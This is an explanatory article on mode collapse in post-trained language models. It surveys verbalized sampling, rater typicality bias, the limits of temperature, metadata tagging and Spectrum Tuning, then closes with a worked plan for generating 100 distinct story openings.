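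Some of the eight losses may be due to chance, so the next step is to run those problems again. For the problems that remain unsolved, the wrong answers help to explain why. If 60 of the 64 attempts at a problem give the same wrong number, the model has probably collapsed to that answer, and more attempts are unlikely to help. If the wrong answers are scattered, the model may only have a low success rate, and it could still solve the problem with more attempts.

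## Getting varied output back

Anyone with a chat window can change how they prompt for variety. Sampling tokens more randomly requires an API that still offers sampling settings, and retraining a model requires its weights. More access doesn't always bring better results, so it makes sense to try changing the prompt first.

### Asking for answers with their probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In each of the three stories they print, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. They then told the model to write five responses, give each a probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. This time one story opened with an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another with the last star going out, and a third with the music stopping because the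 DJ had collapsed.

A collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so a request for one joke gets one particular joke, while a request for five gets a list of five different ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities helps further, because the most typical response then roughly reflects how common each item was in the pretraining text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average of ten replies was close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12), whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, though, so they are not measurements of its token probabilities.

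### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse partly to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward for an answer y includes a bonus for being typical. With the base model's probability p₀(y) as the measure of typicality, the reward is

R(y) = true quality + α × log p₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best solution multiplies p₀(y) by exp(R(y) / β). The bonus contributes exp(α log p₀(y) / β), which equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so

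p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each by 0.16 gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the most likely joke has become even more likely although it is no better than the other two.

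To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from a public dataset. The more typical answer in a pair tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. In four other datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although the rater in one of these datasets was GPT-4 rather than people.

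These values of α apply to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so they must first be divided by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 becomes about 0.003. γ would then be about 3.9 with β at 0.001, but only 1.1 with β at 0.02. The bias is well supported, but its effect on a particular model depends heavily on the training settings.

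It also can't explain the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model as the average difference between the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after SFT 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training, much as in the Think line of Olmo 3. Other models may differ, since *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

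### What the new request gains and costs

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as direct requests. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept 23.8% of the base model's variety with direct requests (a score of 10.8%, compared with 45.4% for the base model) and 66.8% with verbalized sampling (about 30.3%). Verbalized sampling therefore recovered about 56% of the gap, or (30.3 − 10.8) / (45.4 − 10.8).

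The table shows results for stories. The first number in each cell is variety and the second is quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the last column, the user asks for five stories with probabilities and then for five more in the same conversation.

| Model | One story per request | Five, no probabilities | Five, with probabilities | Five, then five more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 / 59.7 | 27.8 / 54.9 | 29.2 / 54.5 | 30.8 / 58.9 |
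| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 / 62.2 | 26.4 / 59.8 | 32.4 / 58.9 | 32.8 / 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 / 63.0 | 41.8 / 59.0 | 49.0 / 58.2 | 48.4 / 60.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.6 / 70.7 | 30.4 / 71.8 | 36.2 / 71.5 | 38.6 / 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8 / 43.8 | 28.6 / 38.2 | 34.8 / 37.8 | 37.2 / 41.1 |

The basic version lowered quality by three to six points in four of the five models. Continuing the conversation recovered much of that loss and kept the variety. All five models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

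For GPT-4.1, most of the gain came from asking for five stories at once. Human raters found the same pattern with jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes averaged 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with a list that included probabilities. Adding probabilities made a bigger difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

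*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on simple questions with many correct answers, asking for probabilities is no better than asking for all the answers in one prompt. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones, while the original verbalized sampling prompt, which asks for probabilities, covered 77.6%. Much of this difference seems to come from where the instructions were placed. The plain request covered 76.3% when the instructions were in the system prompt, and the request for probabilities covered 87.2% when they were in the user's message. It is therefore worth putting the request in the user's message and trying it both with and without probabilities.

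Users can also adjust the variety by asking only for responses with a probability below 0.10, or some lower limit. Quality drops when the list is very long, so Zhang and colleagues asked for five stories at a time. Verbalized sampling produces extra text, which is wasteful unless the user needs several answers.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

In theory, temperature can restore the original probabilities in the joke example. Raising probabilities to the third power is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third, so a temperature of 3 would turn 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But software applies temperature to each token separately, and most of the vocabulary is unsuitable for any given token.

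Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 99.4%. Another 100 tokens that would also make good sense have 0.001% each, and 50,000 that would produce nonsense have 0.00001% each.

| Temperature | Favourite | Other good tokens, total | Nonsense, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | 92.5% | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 47.0% | 2.2% | 50.8% |
| 2.0 | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.3% |

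The other good tokens never get much above 2%, because raising the temperature also raises the nonsense tokens, which start lower but are far more numerous. Errors also add up, so if every choice looked like this one, a ten-token passage at temperature 1.2 would have only about a 49% chance of containing no nonsense. Temperature makes no practical difference for an answer that training has almost eliminated. If the odds of that answer relative to the favourite are one in 10⁴³, a temperature of 2 applied to whole answers would raise those odds only to about one in 3 × 10²¹.

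*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) reports this pattern in real models. The researchers asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for random digits, a task for which they could calculate the probability of every valid answer. Higher temperatures made rare sequences more likely, but the probability of invalid output grew faster. Longer sequences made the trade-off worse. The researchers also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, keeping nearly all output valid can at least halve the effective share of valid answers at each point where the text could branch. After ten such points, at most about a thousandth would be left.

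Users often combine a high temperature with a filter that removes unlikely tokens, such as top-k, top-p or min-p (which keeps only tokens with at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability). None of these filters detects how many good tokens there are at each step. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named US states, a filter given the number of valid tokens at each step produced perfect results, while the ordinary filters did not. In open-ended writing, even that number would not be enough, because good and bad tokens are mixed in the ranking.

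The temperature at which text breaks down varies, so a user can raise the setting by 0.1 at a time, count the distinct usable answers in each batch, and stop when the count no longer rises. Changing the temperature also combines well with verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on two models, and verbalized sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality than direct requests.

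Users who run an open model can also change the chat template, which requires no training. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that removing the template's structure generally makes output more varied.

### Preserving variety from pretraining

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story for eight features, including genre, location and narrative structure, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruct models generally wrote less varied ones, so the gap grew with size. Asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

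They suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit the narrow post-training examples more closely. In their experiments, models that fitted the examples better wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling helped larger models more, perhaps partly because these models had more variety to recover.

Springer and colleagues' remedy separates choosing what to write about from writing it:

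1. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During SFT, they add similar tags to the example answers but don't train the model to predict them. The model learns how to write a good answer for given tags, while its own choice of tags stays about as varied as before.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes a set of tags and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

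The 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56 for variety, the model with ordinary SFT 6.88, and the model with tags 8.30. The tags closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. The model with tags had nearly the same average accuracy on nine standard tests as the model with ordinary SFT (62.3% and 62.4%).

An outside user can't apply this to a finished model, because the tags have to be present during pretraining. When the researchers added them only during SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 after ordinary SFT and 7.67 with the full method. They tested no model larger than 2.5 billion parameters and did no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards, so it isn't clear how much of the variety would remain after a commercial developer's full training.

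### Training a model to match a distribution

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) describe a method for people who have base weights. They collected more than 90 tasks that call for a range of answers, such as many people's opinions or draws from a random process. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs from the same source in random order. The model trains only on predicting the outputs. Because their order is random, the model minimizes its loss by spreading probability over all the possible outputs in the right proportions.

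They then gave models from three families 22 tasks with many correct answers and counted the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts. These are averages over the three families:

| Prompt | Base | Instruct | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The training helps most when the user has no examples to give. With three examples and a description, an ordinary base model does almost as well as the trained model and far better than the instruct model, so prompting a base model this way is worth trying before training anything. If the developer hasn't published the base weights, a restored model such as gpt-oss-20b-base might work instead, though nobody seems to have tested one this way.

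Spectrum-tuned models are worse than instruct models at general tasks and often ignore requirements such as "in five words". They produced more distinct valid answers than the base model on one set of open-ended chat prompts, but not on another. They are better suited to producing many candidates than to serving as a general assistant.

A user who wants a particular distribution must also watch for too much variety. If 80% of people in a survey agree with a statement, a model that simulates the survey and agrees half the time is too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) addresses both too little variety and too much.

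### Story patterns that stay the same

Other methods try to protect variety during preference training. DivPO, for example, favours answers that are both good and rare, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). But a model can pass the usual tests of variety and still tell stories the same way.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines emotional arcs (how a story's mood rises and falls) and types of opening in creative writing. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. Measures based on wording or embeddings can miss this, because a story about a lighthouse and one about a bank robbery have very different embeddings even if both begin with someone waking up and end in quiet hope. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

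If that is right, a method without a preference reward, such as Spectrum Tuning, might avoid this problem, but its published tests don't measure arcs or openings. The results for verbalized sampling, which rely mainly on embeddings, don't measure them either. Springer and colleagues include narrative structure but average it with seven other features, so a gain in locations or names could hide a loss in structure.

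### How much can be repaired without training?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that restoring variety requires more training, and *PRISM* (2026) cites their work in support of a new training method. That conclusion is too strong if it means that prompts can't help. Verbalized sampling recovered about 56% of the gap in Tulu 3's poems without changing any weights, so much of the variety was still in the model. The other 44% could be gone, or a better prompt might recover some of it.

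No method that leaves the weights unchanged has been shown to restore all of a base model's variety. Springer and colleagues' prompts left a gap in every instruct model they tested, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues give good reasons why filtering tokens by likelihood can't close it. Full recovery may not be worth having, because some of that variety is off-topic text. Most users just need enough good, different answers for the job.

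### Choosing a method for 100 story openings

Suppose a writing teacher wants 100 distinct story openings and has only a chat model. The teacher first has to decide what "distinct" means. A sensible rule is that two openings are the same if the same thing happens to the same kind of person, even if the names and wording differ.

Verbalized sampling is the natural choice here, because the teacher needs many answers and can use all five from each request. Fifty new conversations would produce 250 candidates. After removing the poor ones, the teacher picks one opening at random from each conversation and counts how many of the 50 are distinct. (Openings from the same list would make the model look more varied than it is, since the model tries not to repeat itself within a list.) If the model were choosing among D equally likely openings, the expected number of distinct ones in n independent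 draws would be

D × (1 − (1 − 1/D)ⁿ)

If 45 of the 50 openings are distinct, D is about 230, and roughly 130 independent draws should contain 100 distinct openings. If only 35 are distinct, D is about 65, and repeating the same prompt is unlikely ever to produce 100. Real openings aren't equally likely, so some rare ones will exist beyond the 65, but they could take a very long time to appear.

In that case the teacher can supply some of the variety. Ten settings, ten events and five types of opening make 500 combinations, and the teacher can choose among them at random with a program or dice. The resulting openings are weak evidence of the model's own variety, but that doesn't matter to the class. A teacher with open weights could instead give a base model a description and three very different openings, generate several hundred more at temperature 1, and have a chat model discard the bad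 ones.

To check the final set, the teacher can use embeddings to find the most similar pairs and read those first, then read 100 pairs chosen at random. Even three matches among the random pairs are a sign of substantial repetition. A set of 100 openings contains 4,950 pairs, so a match rate of 3% implies about 150 matching pairs, as many as if the set consisted of 25 openings, each told in four different ways.

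Embeddings won't reveal a repeated type of opening, so the teacher should also label each opening, for example as dialogue, description, action or waking up, either by hand or with a second model, and count how many main characters have each name. Human writers have habits too, so the teacher should label 100 openings from published stories in the same way for comparison. If 30 of the model's openings begin with someone waking up and only 5 of the published ones do, the teacher should replace some of those 30, even if they are all about different things.
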